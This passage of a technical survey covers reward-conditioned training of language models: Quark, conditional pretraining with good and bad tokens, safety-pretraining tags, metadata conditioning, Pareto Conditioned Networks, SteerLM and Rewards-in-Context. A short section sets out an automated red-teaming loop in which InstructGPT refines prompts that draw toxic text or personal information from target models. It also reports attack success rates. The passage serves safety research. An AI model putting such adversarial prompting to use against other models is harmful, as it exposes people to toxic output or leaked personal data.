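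The penalty in InstructGPT's training is computed only from the tokens the model sampled, and it affects the model through the reward. Quark's penalty compares the full distributions and can be differentiated directly, which Lu and colleagues suggest may make training easier. Quark also drops the value function that PPO, the policy gradient algorithm behind InstructGPT, uses to stabilize its updates. Sorting responses into bands stabilizes training instead, because an extreme score can only put a response in the top or bottom band.

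The number of bands limits how much one round of conditioning can raise a response's probability. If a fifth of a prompt's responses in the pool are in the top band, the return coverage is 0.2, and under perfect training a request for r₅ can make a response at most five times as likely as it is in the pool. With ten bands and a coverage of 0.1, the limit would be ten times. Later rounds start from a better pool, so the gains accumulate.

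### Toxicity

Lu and colleagues applied Quark to GPT-2 large, a 2019 model with fewer than a billion parameters. They trained it on 85,000 prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*. The prompts are the openings of web texts and average about 12 tokens. The reward came from Perspective API, a Google service that rates how rude, disrespectful or unreasonable a comment is. They then tested the model by having it generate 25 continuations for each of 10,000 non-toxic prompts.

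The table gives three measures. Average maximum toxicity is the score of the most toxic of the 25 continuations, averaged over prompts. The next column gives the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation. *Perplexity* measures how poorly a larger GPT-2 model predicts the text, so lower values usually mean more fluent text.

| Model | Average maximum toxicity | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity |
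|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.527 | 52.0% | 11.31 |
| Trained further on non-toxic text | 0.428 | 36.0% | 31.21 |
| DExperts | 0.314 | 12.8% | 32.41 |
| PPO | 0.218 | 4.4% | 14.27 |
| Quark | 0.196 | 3.5% | 12.47 |

DExperts, the best of the older methods compared, adjusts the model's word probabilities as it generates text, using one model trained on wanted text and another trained on unwanted text. PPO and Quark both made GPT-2 far less toxic than DExperts did, and they damaged its fluency much less.

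Quark's lead over PPO is small, and Lu and colleagues report no error bars because they lacked the resources for enough repeated runs. The lead was wider on prompts for short stories, which neither model had trained on. Quark produced a toxic continuation for 1.8% of these prompts, and PPO did for 4.8%. Quark also trained faster and with fewer parameters, taking about 100 GPU hours.

Human raters saw less of a difference when they compared pairs of continuations for 100 prompts from each dataset. On the web prompts, they judged Quark's text less toxic than GPT-2's in 21% of comparisons and more toxic in 7%. Quark and PPO tied on these prompts at 12% each, although the paper's text describes Quark as less toxic than every other method. Quark did beat PPO on the story prompts, by 15% to 8%. Raters had no preference in most comparisons, which is understandable because they read a couple of continuations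 drawn at random, while the automatic measure uses the worst of 25. They found Quark's text more fluent than PPO's, by 28% to 18%, and more relevant to the prompt, by 22% to 14%.

The automatic scores also depend on the version of Perspective API, which Google frequently retrains, as Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) point out in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*. When they rescored the models on a well-known leaderboard with a newer version, the ranking changed. Lu and colleagues ran PPO and Quark themselves but copied the other scores in their table, including those for DExperts, from an earlier paper. The comparison between Quark and PPO is therefore safer than the one between Quark and DExperts. Later papers have copied Quark's scores in turn. *Large Language Models can be Strong Self-Detoxifiers* (2024) lists them beside newer methods,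 with a warning that the API versions may differ.

Perspective API will shut down after 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. The code that Lu and colleagues released calls the API for rewards during training, so the experiment can't run in its published form after that date.

The 2022 experiments used models that were small even then and only had them continue snippets of web text, so the results don't show how well reward tokens would work in a large chatbot that has to follow instructions. The choice between reward tokens and reinforcement learning methods like PPO is also less strict now, since *RC-GRPO* (2026) uses a high-reward and a low-reward token inside reinforcement learning.

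### Sentiment and repetition

For the sentiment task, Lu and colleagues used the same model and settings, and the reward was a classifier's estimate of how positive the text is. The task is hard when the prompt's sentiment is the opposite of the one requested.

| Model | Positive continuations of negative prompts (aim: high) | Positive continuations of positive prompts (aim: low) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.0% | 99.1% |
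| CTRL | 18.9% | 79.1% |
| PPO | 43.1% | 32.2% |
| Quark | 46.6% | 27.5% |

CTRL's codes shifted the text toward the requested sentiment, but much less than Quark's tokens did. The models differ in size and training data, so the labels may not explain the whole gap. Even with Quark, fewer than half of the continuations of negative prompts were positive. The task was easy on neutral prompts, where 95% of Quark's continuations were positive.

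The repetition task used the smallest GPT-2 model, which tends to repeat itself when it always picks the most likely next word. In one sample, the same officer is promoted to lieutenant colonel year after year. The reward was the variety of word sequences in the text, and Lu and colleagues divided it into eight bands. Quark cut the share of repeated word pairs from 69% to 40%. *Unlikelihood training*, an older method that directly lowers the probability of repeated words, cut it to 24%. A reward label is a less direct way to correct a fault that the loss can penalize. Combining the two methods worked best, reducing the share to 19%, and raters gave the combination 3.87 out of 5 overall, close to the 4.07 they gave real Wikipedia text.

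The reward covered variety and nothing else, though. In a sample from the combined method, the officer dies in 1953 and marries in 1963.

Each of these runs had a single reward. Lu and colleagues left the control of several rewards at once to future work.

### Which parts mattered

Lu and colleagues tested what each part contributes by changing one or two parts at a time and measuring toxicity on a separate set of prompts. In the table, "variety" is the number of distinct word pairs relative to the length of the text.

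| New samples come from | Bands used in training | Average maximum toxicity | Perplexity | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model with the top token | All | 0.194 | 12.72 | 0.79 |
| New model with random tokens | All | 0.286 | 12.40 | 0.80 |
| Original model | All | 0.291 | 12.53 | 0.78 |
| New model with the top token | Top only | 0.115 | 21.92 | 0.43 |
| New model without tokens | Top only | 0.263 | 14.19 | 0.73 |

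The third row is the closest to the decision transformer's set-up, because all the data come from one unchanging behaviour policy. Conditioning alone lowers toxicity on the test prompts to 0.291, a large improvement on GPT-2's 0.527. Exploration with the top token accounts for the rest of the reduction. It has a bigger effect on how often anything toxic appears, cutting the share of prompts that drew a toxic continuation from 18.3% to 3.5%. Exploring with random tokens is hardly better than sampling from the original model, so the new samples have to come from requests for high reward.

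Training on the top band alone gives the lowest toxicity in the table, but variety falls by almost half. Lu and colleagues suspect that the model overfits to the few responses it trains on. Including bad responses in training therefore helps keep the output varied, even when only good responses are wanted.

The last row, which differs from the fourth only in having no token, is harder to interpret. Lu and colleagues take its worse toxicity score (0.263, against 0.115) as evidence that the tokens help. But if the model trains only on the top band, the same token precedes every example and so carries no information about reward. Some other difference between the runs may explain the gap.

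The KL penalty had little effect. Without it, toxicity was 0.192 instead of 0.194, and perplexity rose from 12.72 to 13.29. One explanation is that the imitation term already keeps the model close to the original, since every response in the pool came from the original model or a version fine-tuned from it. Increasing the penalty's weight, β, made the text more fluent but slightly more toxic. An approximate penalty like the one used with PPO did worse than the exact version and no better than no penalty.

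Using more bands reduced toxicity but made the text slightly less fluent, as the limit on one round of conditioning would suggest. Exploring more often, with the same number of updates, also reduced toxicity and made the text more varied.

Lu and colleagues also tracked the text that each token produced during training. At every stage, higher tokens produced less toxic text, so the model had learned the whole scale, not just the highest token. Toxicity also fell over time under all five tokens, including r₁, because exploration filled the pool with nontoxic responses and made even the bottom fifth less toxic.

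## What happens when quality labels are built into pretraining?

Quark starts with a model that already writes toxic text and trains it to stop. The model learned to write such text in *pretraining*, the much longer first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of documents. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) moved the reward labels into that first stage.

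### Good and bad tokens

In their method, conditional training, a program scores every sentence in the training documents, or every line if the document is code. It puts a "good" token before each sentence that scores above a threshold and a "bad" token before the rest. Here is how this might work for a short match report, with invented toxicity scores.

| Sentence | Estimated toxicity | Token in front |
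|---|---|---|
| The match ended 2–1. | 0.0004 | good |
| The referee is a blind old fool. | 0.93 | bad |
| The teams meet again on Saturday. | 0.0004 | good |

The actual threshold for toxicity was 0.00056, so even a slightly doubtful sentence counted as bad. For the other two tasks, a single fault was enough.

To generate text, the program starts with a good token and sets the probability of the bad token to zero. For prose, it also blocks further good tokens, so each sample has only one label. For code, the model can write a good token before each new line, and the program deletes these tokens afterwards.

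Korbak and colleagues left a random 1% of sentences unlabelled. They measured general ability partly by how well a model predicted text from GPT-3, a much larger model. That text has no labels between its sentences, so a model trained only on labelled sentences would not have been trained on anything like it. Leaving out a few labels improved this measure slightly and barely changed how much unwanted text the model produced.

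### One label per sentence

The decision transformer's return-to-go also changes as the sequence goes on, and Korbak and colleagues note the similarity between the two methods. But a good token covers only the next sentence, so there is no running total to reduce after each good sentence.

Labelling each sentence also shows the model where the fault is. A single label for the match report would put the insult and the two harmless sentences in the same class. With three labels, the model gets two examples of good sentences, one of which shows how to return to civil language after an insult. Korbak and colleagues found that labelling sentences or lines worked substantially better than labelling whole documents.

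The disadvantage is that the label ignores what a sentence leads to. A polite sentence that sets up an insult still counts as good. A return-to-go at the same point would include the penalty for the insult.

### Six training objectives

Korbak and colleagues compared conditional training with plain pretraining and four other ways to use the scores. Let x be a document with sentences x¹, …, xⁿ, let R be the reward (for toxicity, the estimated probability with a minus sign), and let cⁱ be the good or bad token for sentence xⁱ. Training maximises the sum of one of these quantities over all documents:

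- Plain pretraining: log π(x)
- Filtering: log π(x) if the average of R(x¹), …, R(xⁿ) is above a threshold, and 0 otherwise
- Conditional training: log π(c¹, x¹, …, cⁿ, xⁿ)

Filtering drops whole documents, so the researchers repeated the remaining ones to keep the number of training tokens equal. In conditional training, the model predicts the labels as well as the rest of the text, so it also learns which label is likely to come next.

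The other three objectives keep all the text but treat bad sentences differently. Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of every token in a bad sentence. Reward-weighted regression multiplies each sentence's imitation loss by exp(R/β), the same factor as in the KL-penalised optimum. Advantage-weighted regression first subtracts a learned prediction of the reward, so a sentence counts for more if its reward is higher than predicted.

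### The experiment

Each model used the smallest GPT-2 architecture (124 million parameters) and was trained from scratch on 3.32 billion tokens, which is roughly the best amount for that size according to published scaling laws.

| Task | Training text | What the scorer measures |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid toxic language | 1.95 million documents from the Pile, a public text collection | Probability of toxicity, from a classifier called Detoxify |
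| Avoid personal information | Same as above | Names, addresses, phone numbers and similar items per character |
| Follow PEP8, the Python style guide | 1.5 million Python files from GitHub | Style violations per character |

The researchers then drew 4,096 samples from each model without a prompt. They scored these with the same programs that had scored the training data, so any insult Detoxify misses would go unnoticed in both the labels and the results.

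### Results without a prompt

Plain pretraining gave an average toxicity score of 0.0141, and conditional training gave 0.0011, about a thirteenth as high. The worst samples' scores fell by a similar factor. Scores under conditional training and filtering were still falling when training ended, so more data might have lowered them further.

Conditional training also scored best on personal information, while filtering did better on Python style. But filtering reduced general ability more than any other method on both tasks, as measured by how well the models predicted text from GPT-3 or, for code, from a larger code model. Unlikelihood training greatly reduced toxicity but helped little on the other two tasks.

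The two regression methods hardly improved on plain pretraining, perhaps because their weights were too mild. For toxicity, the reward runs from −1 to 0, and reward-weighted regression used β = 1. Even a sentence that is certainly toxic then gets a weight of exp(−1), or about 0.37, compared with 1 for a harmless sentence, so the model still learns to imitate it, but more slowly.

Korbak and colleagues tested whether the models had learned useful things about language by training them further on eight tasks from GLUE, a benchmark of language understanding. The table gives average scores.

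| Pretraining objective | Toxicity models | Personal-information models |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Advantage-weighted | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| Reward-weighted | 58.2 | 70.1 |

Conditional training stayed close to plain pretraining on both tasks and did slightly better at predicting the last word of a passage. Its lead over filtering was small compared with the variation between repeated runs, which was typically half a point or more.

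For code, filtering was the better choice. On HumanEval, where a model must write programs that pass tests, every method that used the scores did worse than plain pretraining. The one exception was filtering, which matched plain pretraining only when each model had 100 attempts per problem.

Conditional training somewhat narrowed the range of words across samples, but it didn't make individual samples much more repetitive. None of the methods reduced the output to a few stock texts.

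### Red-teaming

Korbak and colleagues also tested the models against an adversary, a practice called *red-teaming*. InstructGPT played the adversary and improved its prompts over ten rounds:

1. Score each prompt in a pool by how bad the target model's responses to it are, on average.
2. Draw four prompts from the pool, favouring those with the worst responses.
3. Show these four to InstructGPT as examples, ask it for more prompts of the same kind, and add its 20 answers to the pool.

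After ten rounds, conditional training still beat plain pretraining by up to a factor of ten on toxicity and personal information. Unlikelihood training was by far the most robust method against toxic prompts, but the least robust for personal information. Every model got worse from round to round, with no sign of levelling off.

Some individual prompts produced worse results than the averages. The most effective prompt for eliciting toxic text drew responses with an average score of 0.96 from the plain model and 0.16 from the conditional model. But for personal information, the most effective prompt scored higher against the conditional model (0.058) than against the plain one (0.036). That prompt was a numbered list of email addresses, which a model is likely to continue with more addresses.

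In these tests, the program put the good token directly before the adversary's prompt. A good token followed by a list of email addresses almost never occurs in the training data, where such a list would have a bad token in front. Imitating the data therefore gives the model little guidance about what to write next.

### Why keep the bad text?

By the Bayes formula, a perfectly trained model given the good token writes only good sentences, in the same proportions as in the data. A model trained only on the good sentences would learn the same probabilities, so with unlimited data, labelling sentences has no advantage over deleting the bad ones.

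Real data are limited, and bad sentences contain useful information. A model can learn correct grammar from the insult in the match report, as well as the fact that matches have referees. Conditional training keeps such sentences in the data but marks them with the bad token, so the model can learn from them without writing insults when prompted for good text. Korbak and colleagues add that good text is already scarce, and that earlier studies found filtering could damage a model's abilities and amplify social biases.

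Two labels can be enough because the aim is to remove unwanted text rather than to find exceptional text. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) extends the Bayesian view to alignment in general, with human preferences as the evidence.

A later experiment supports keeping some bad text even without labels. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) found that models trained on more toxic data wrote more toxic text at first but were easier to detoxify. Their internal representation of toxicity was more distinct from other features, which may make toxicity easier to suppress. Too much toxic data reversed the benefit.

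### Labels from the start or only at the end

Developers usually pretrain a model on plain text and correct its behaviour later. To imitate this, Korbak and colleagues took models that had completed 50% or 90% of their training on plain text and used conditional training for the rest. The final scores for personal information were as follows.

| When the labels were present | Score (lower is better) |
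|---|---|
| All of training | 0.0013 |
| Last 50% | 0.0018 |
| Last 10% | 0.0023 |

Labelling from the start gave better scores on all three tasks. Red-teaming for personal information took ten rounds to make the model trained with labels throughout perform as badly as a finetuned model did after one.

This doesn't prove that early labels matter more than late ones, because the model with labels throughout also saw two or ten times as many of them. Adding two new tokens to a trained model's vocabulary also disrupted it for about the first 100 million tokens of finetuning, nearly a third of the shorter run. The researchers also tried finetuning by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, but left it out of the comparison because the results weren't competitive.

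Google used a similar method in PaLM 2, a much larger language model released in 2023. According to *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), labelling only a fraction of the pretraining documents was enough to reduce toxicity drastically. Korbak and colleagues also mention PaLM 2's good toxicity results. If labelling a fraction is enough, scoring the data costs less.

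### Tags that mark harmful text

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) added labels to the pretraining data of a 1.7-billion-parameter model, about 14 times the size of the model in the 2023 experiment. They labeled only harmful text, inserting a warning tag at random positions amounting to 5% of the passage's length.

A search procedure called SafeBeam uses this warning tag while generating several candidate continuations in parallel. After each new token, it checks how likely the model is to produce the tag next. It discards the half of the candidates where the tag is most likely, then keeps the most probable of the rest. The tag therefore works more like a value function than a reward token, because SafeBeam uses the tag's probability to predict a bad outcome, whereas a user puts a reward token in the prompt to request a good one.

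Maini and colleagues also rewrote harmful web pages to explain the harm, and added example refusals and moral lessons. They measured the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with. All the models had rates near zero straight after safety training. Differences appeared after further training on ordinary maths problems, which is known to erode safety training.

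| Pretraining data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
| The above plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The above plus moral lessons | 20.0% |
| The above plus tags, with SafeBeam | 8.4% |

Removing all the unsafe text made the model less safe, which is consistent with the argument for keeping it in some form. The tags and SafeBeam together account for the last large drop.

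Maini and colleagues also tried adding tags only during finetuning. The attack success rate was about 30%, compared with about 8% when tags were added during pretraining. But the finetuned model started from standard pretraining, while the 8% figure matches the result for the full recipe, which also included rewritten text, refusals and moral lessons. At least part of the gap may therefore come from this other data rather than from when the tags were added.

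Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested the timing more directly in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* They trained models of the same size on 600 billion tokens and introduced the tags and other safety data at the start, after 20% of training or after 60%. The models that received this data later trained only on safe text until then.

The best time to introduce safety data depended on how the model generated text. With SafeBeam, starting at once generally gave the safest models, which makes sense because SafeBeam relies on a well-learned tag. However, a later start did better against an attack that optimises a string of characters to break the model's defences. With ordinary sampling, starting after 20% or 60% of pretraining usually worked best. Models that started at once averaged 37.2% on standard ability tests, against 36.1% for models trained only on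 safe text, so the early safety data did no visible harm to ability.

### Labels that aren't rewards

Labels can also help a model learn faster, even if they don't grade the text. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each document's web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of its text. The loss covered only the document, so the model didn't learn to predict the domain. They left the domains out for the last 10% of training.

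A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten benchmarks. A standard model averaged 55.7% with the same number of tokens and needed 240 billion to match it. Without the final unlabelled phase, the first model's average fell to 50.3% when the prompts had no domain. Korbak and colleagues left 1% of sentences unlabelled because of a milder version of this problem.

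The domain doesn't need to mean anything to speed up learning. Replacing each domain with a random string gave the same 56.7%, so the benefit seems to come from marking which documents belong together. But the meaning matters for steering the model. The model scored 60.9% on a test of common sense when the address of a trivia site was placed before the questions, and 53.6% when the address was that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts.

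Gao and colleagues also repeated the 2023 toxicity test. When given Wikipedia's address first, their model was several times less likely to produce toxic text than a standard model given no address. So a source label can act as a rough quality label, even though nobody scored the documents for toxicity.

*Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) compared different kinds of labels on models with 1.5 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens. One label was a score for how educational a document is. When the score came before the text as a two-digit number, the model matched standard pretraining after only 60 billion tokens. Rounding the score to 3, 4 or 5 removed this benefit. All the documents had already passed a quality filter, so the rounded scores differed little between them.

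When the label comes after the document, the model learns to predict it. The rounded score worked better there than the precise one. Fan and colleagues suspect that predicting the exact number takes up too much of the model's capacity. Training with the best labels in this position matched standard pretraining after 80 billion tokens.

These experiments tested general ability with the label left blank, so they don't show whether a model writes better text when the user requests a high score. The gains were also small. The precise score raised the benchmark average from 46.7% to 47.3%, and five new tokens that were the same for every document, and so carried no information, raised it to 47.1%.

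Training with labels can also make a model perform worse without them. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports that, in experiments with artificial grammars, models trained with labels were less accurate than models trained without them at inferring a text's hidden structure from a short prompt, but equally accurate with longer prompts. A label supplies information that the model would otherwise have to infer from the text, so the model gets less practice at inferring it.

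### Does the 2023 result hold for larger models?

Maini and colleagues got good results from harmfulness tags at 1.7 billion parameters, and PaLM 2 is evidence that toxicity labels can work in a much larger model. Gao and colleagues found gains from domain labels in models with up to 8 billion parameters, although the gain at that size was only 0.6 points. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a model that uses 11 billion parameters for each token, was also pretrained with labels, but they describe a text's type, language, topic and source, not its quality.

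None of these studies repeats the 2023 paper's comparison, which used the same scores for conditional training, filtering and the other objectives, so it is unclear whether conditional training would keep its advantage in a large model with far more data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes the effect of scale on safety measures in pretraining as unknown. It also reports that adding a small amount of text about well-behaved AI near the end of pretraining can work about as well as using ten times as much throughout, which is another reason to doubt that labels always need to be present from the start.

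Having only two tokens also limits what a user can ask for, and the developer has to choose what "good" means before an expensive training run. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) respond to this in *Steerable by Design* by giving a 3-billion-parameter model a separate control channel with hundreds of features.

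## How did one requested reward become a vector in the prompt?

Very different responses can receive the same label when the label is a single number. Suppose raters score responses from 1 to 5 for helpfulness and for harmlessness, and the label is the average. Detailed instructions for something dangerous might score (5, 1) and a flat refusal (1, 5). Both get the label 3, so a user who requests a 3 could receive either. If the label is the whole reward vector, the two responses have different labels and the user can choose which kind to request.

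Requesting several rewards instead of one hardly changes the training. The loss is still −log π(a|s, g), except that g is now a list of numbers, and the Bayes formula still describes what perfect training learns. Choosing the request is harder. With one reward, the user can ask for a lot of it, but when objectives conflict, there may be no behaviour that achieves the maximum of every reward.

### Pareto Conditioned Networks

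Schmidhuber's 2019 proposal already allowed rewards to be lists of numbers. *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (Reymond, Bargiacchi and Nowé, 2022) used such rewards in a method for finding a whole Pareto front with one network. The network receives the state, a desired return for each objective and a desired horizon, and it outputs a probability for each action. Its inputs are those of upside-down reinforcement learning, with a vector in place of the single return. The network multiplies features of the command by features of the state, as in the more reliable agents of Srivastava and colleagues.

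Upside-down reinforcement learning keeps the episodes with the highest returns and then requests a slightly higher return. When returns are vectors, there is no single highest value, so Reymond and colleagues choose each new request differently.

1. Pick a random episode from the Pareto front of the data collected so far, and copy its return vector and length.
2. Pick one objective and raise its target by a random amount, up to one standard deviation of that objective's returns along the front.
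3. Play an episode under this command and store it, labelled with the returns it actually earned.

Suppose the parcel robot has two objectives, parcels delivered and energy saved, and its best episodes so far earned (6, −80), (4, −50) and (2, −30). The program might pick the middle episode and request (5, −50), one more parcel for the same energy. Changing only one objective keeps the request close to a result in the network's training data. If the robot then delivers one parcel and uses 9 units of energy, the remaining request is (4, −41).

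To decide which episodes to keep, the program ranks them by their distance from the current front and doubles the penalty for those in crowded regions. Without some way to preserve variety, the loop would keep collecting episodes with the same few trade-offs.

Requesting returns lets a user specify outcomes that no preference weights would select. Suppose the only achievable outcomes are (5, 1), (2.5, 2.5) and (1, 5), all of which are on the Pareto front. With weights of 0.5 each, the outer two score 3 and the middle one scores 2.5. Shifting weight toward either objective raises one of the outer scores above 3 and leaves the middle score at 2.5. No weights will therefore select the middle outcome, although someone who wants balance might well prefer it. That person can request it directly by setting a target of (2.5, 2.5).

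Deep Sea Treasure, a standard test problem, has a front with this kind of dent. A submarine trades fuel against treasure, and there are ten best compromises. The Pareto network found all ten. The Radial Algorithm, which trains a separate policy for each of several weightings, found only the two extremes. The other comparison method, an evolution strategy called MONES, found a few of the points in between, but the ones it found varied a lot from run to run.

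The table shows the largest shortfall from any point on the true front to the nearest outcome the method found, averaged over five runs, so lower is better.

| Task | Pareto network | MONES | Radial Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Sea Treasure (2 objectives) | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Minecart (3 objectives) | 0.27 | 1.60 | 1.00 |
| Crossroad (2 objectives) | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.41 |

Researchers more often report the *hypervolume*, the area or volume of all the outcomes that a method's results match or beat. For the outcomes (5, 2), (4, 4) and (2, 5), measured from (0, 0), the hypervolume is 20, and without (4, 4) it drops to 16. But a method can miss many outcomes and still score well. On Deep Sea Treasure, the Radial Algorithm missed eight of the ten compromises, yet its hypervolume was within 2% of the Pareto network's.

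Reymond and colleagues also built a maze that can have any number of objectives and tested up to nine. MONES matched or beat their method on the largest shortfall with four or fewer objectives, but did much worse with more. The Radial Algorithm required too much computation beyond five objectives, because the number of weightings it needs grows exponentially.

*Exploring the Pareto Front of Multi-Objective COVID-19 Mitigation Policies Using Reinforcement Learning* (Reymond, Hayes and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to a simulation of Belgium's exit from its first lockdown. Each week, the policy chose what share of work, school and leisure contacts to allow. The two rewards were negative counts, one of infections or hospital admissions and the other of missed social contacts. The network learned to ease restrictions when hospital admissions were low enough.

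### Weights and returns in the same input

The Pareto network collects its own episodes, but Zhu, Dang and Grover (2023) used a fixed set of recordings in *Scaling Pareto-Efficient Decision Making Via Offline Multi-Objective RL*. They collected 1.8 million episodes from simulated robots with two or three objectives each, such as speed and saving energy. They chose the policy for each episode to suit a particular set of preference weights and recorded those weights with the episode.

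They then extended both the decision transformer and the simpler network of Emmons and colleagues to take preference weights and a vector of returns as commands, with each return multiplied by its weight. The transformer tended to ignore the weights when they were a separate item in the sequence, but followed them better when they were attached to every state, action and return.

A user of this system sets only the weights, so the program has to work out which returns to request. Zhu and colleagues fitted a linear regression to the expert episodes to predict the returns from the weights. If experts with a 70% weight on speed typically earned a certain return for speed and another for energy, the program requests those. Requesting the highest recorded return for every objective would be a poor choice, because no single episode earned them all.

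On the expert recordings, the simpler network reached 92% to 101% of the hypervolume of the policies that produced the data. Plain imitation with the weights as input reached 59% to 99%, so the returns helped even though all the demonstrators were experts. A version of conservative Q-learning that also received the weights did well on some robots but reached only 16% on another.

In another test, on the two-objective HalfCheetah, Zhu and colleagues replaced the return vector with a single weighted sum. The result suggests that weights and return vectors carry much the same information.

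| Model | Hypervolume with a return vector | Hypervolume with one number |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with weights | 5.73 | 5.70 |
| Simple network with weights | 5.78 | 5.78 |
| Transformer without weights | 5.59 | 4.43 |
| Simple network without weights | 4.19 | 2.89 |

The vector matters a great deal when it is the only indication of the trade-off the user wants. When the weights already indicate the trade-off, the vector adds almost nothing to the hypervolume, although it made results more consistent between runs. This evidence comes from one robot with two objectives, but it helps explain why later methods could use either kind of command.

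### The same step in language models

Researchers in language modelling seem to have arrived at reward vectors separately. Zhu and colleagues don't cite the Pareto network, and the language-model papers *Tailoring Self-Rationalizers with Multi-Reward Distillation* (2023) and *Rewards-in-Context* (2024) cite neither of these control papers. A third, *SteerLM* (2023), mentions the decision transformer but neither of the vector methods. A missing citation doesn't prove that nobody had read the other work. But all of these methods build on single-reward ones, and extending those to several rewards was an obvious next step for each group. Quark, for example, had one reward token, and its successors needed several.

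In *Tailoring Self-Rationalizers with Multi-Reward Distillation*, Ramnath, Joshi and colleagues (2023) went from one requested reward to several to improve how small language models explain their answers. The model reads a question, writes a short explanation and then gives its answer. Four separate rewards measure whether the explanation is plausible, avoids repetition and supports the correct answer, and whether the answer itself is right.

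Their method runs Quark's sorting step separately for each reward. It uses five bands for each of the three explanation rewards and two for correctness (right or wrong), which makes 17 reward tokens. Every training example has four of them, one for each reward. For example, an explanation might be in the top band for variety, the third for plausibility and the lowest for support, and still lead to the right answer. The objective is the same as Quark's, but with four tokens instead of one. At test time, the model receives the top token for every reward.

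The order of the tokens is another choice. Four sets can appear in 24 orders, too many to test, so Ramnath and colleagues ordered them by how well the model already did on each property. They also tried adding the sets one at a time during training.

The most informative comparison is with a version of Quark that multiplies the four rewards together and uses a single set of tokens. The overall score in the table is the average of the four measures after each is rescaled to a common range.

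| Dataset | Ordinary finetuning | One token for the product | Separate tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 58.7 | 59.8 | 60.9 |
| QuaRel | 75.5 | 76.7 | 78.4 |
| OpenBookQA | 66.8 | 66.5 | 68.6 |
| NumerSense | 66.2 | 67.7 | 70.0 |
| QASC | 64.5 | 63.6 | 66.4 |

Separate tokens scored one to three points higher than the product on all five datasets. A product is low whenever any one factor is low, so unlike separate tokens, it can't show which property scored low. Adding the sets of tokens one at a time raised the StrategyQA score further, to 63.3, but made little difference on the other datasets. People preferred the new explanations to those from ordinary finetuning on 67% to 83% of questions, depending on the dataset.

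Using several rewards doesn't help if the rewards are poor. When Ramnath and colleagues tried a weak reward for factual accuracy, the model repeated simple truths. For example, when asked whether a snow leopard can swim, it wrote twice that the snow leopard is a cat. They added the reward for variety to stop the repetition, but the model then began to leave its explanations unfinished.

### SteerLM

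*SteerLM* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) writes the scores as ordinary text instead of adding reward tokens to the vocabulary. The input lists named attributes, each with a whole number from 0 to 9, such as quality 6, toxicity 0 and humor 9. The user can change any number before each response.

The team, from the chip company NVIDIA, trained the system in four steps.

1. Train a language model to predict the attribute scores of a response. The training data are conversations from Open Assistant, a volunteer project in which people rated each response on many attributes. Dong and colleagues used seven of them.
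2. Use this model to score other conversations that have no such ratings, and rescore the Open Assistant ones. This adds data and evens out differences between strict and lenient raters.
3. Train a second model to write each response given the prompt and its predicted scores.
4. Ask the second model for responses with quality 9, score what it writes with the first model, and train it again on these responses with their new scores.

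Step 3 is return-conditioned training with a vector of seven returns, all predicted by a model. Step 4 is one round of the loop in Quark and upside-down reinforcement learning, again with hindsight labels. In this step, Dong and colleagues requested only combinations of scores that occur in the training data, a simple way to avoid requesting an impossible combination.

In a test on 80 prompts, GPT-4 graded each model's response alongside one from ChatGPT 3.5. The 43-billion-parameter SteerLM model scored 104.2% of ChatGPT's total, and a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 scored 102.6%. A 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback scored 94.2%.

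This is a good result for a method that uses only the ordinary imitation loss, but the models differ in size, pretraining and data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the attribute scores. It also doesn't test steering, because every SteerLM response used the same setting, with quality and helpfulness at 9 and everything else at 0.

Whether responses match the requested scores was a weak point. *HelpSteer2* (2024), which describes a later dataset and models, points out that the original training doesn't explicitly enforce a match. Its revised method, SteerLM 2.0, builds the Bayes formula into the training. If a model can estimate P(a|x, y), the probability that response y to prompt x has the attributes a, then the ideal policy is

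P(y|x, a) ∝ P(y|x) · P(a|x, y)

The original SteerLM model writes several responses to each prompt, and a KL loss then pulls the new model's probabilities towards this ideal. A response that misses the requested attributes therefore becomes less likely, whereas the original method would have used it as a training example for the attributes it did have.

Conditioning can also move a model far from its starting point, as happened when *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) reimplemented SteerLM. The resulting model also had a very high perplexity. The paper's own method, which puts written feedback in the prompt instead of scores, kept the model close to where it started. The reimplementation collected scores and responses differently from the original, so the result may not apply to NVIDIA's models.

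### Rewards-in-Context

SteerLM lets users request any combination of scores but doesn't help them find a good one. Yang and colleagues designed *Rewards-in-Context* for users who know only how much they care about each objective. It converts their preference weights into target scores and writes those scores into the prompt.

The first stage of training uses a fixed dataset. For each prompt x and response y, the program runs N reward models, rescales each reward to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the dataset, and rounds it to one decimal place. It then adds the scores to the end of the prompt, each after a short marker that names its reward. A prompt might end with "harmless 0.8, helpful −1.2". The loss is

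−Σᵢ log π(yᵢ | x, r₁(x, y), …, r_N(x, y), y₍<i₎)

where yᵢ is the i-th token of the response. A score of −1.2 means 1.2 standard deviations below average, whatever scale the reward model used. The program doesn't filter the data at this stage, so the model learns from good and bad responses alike.

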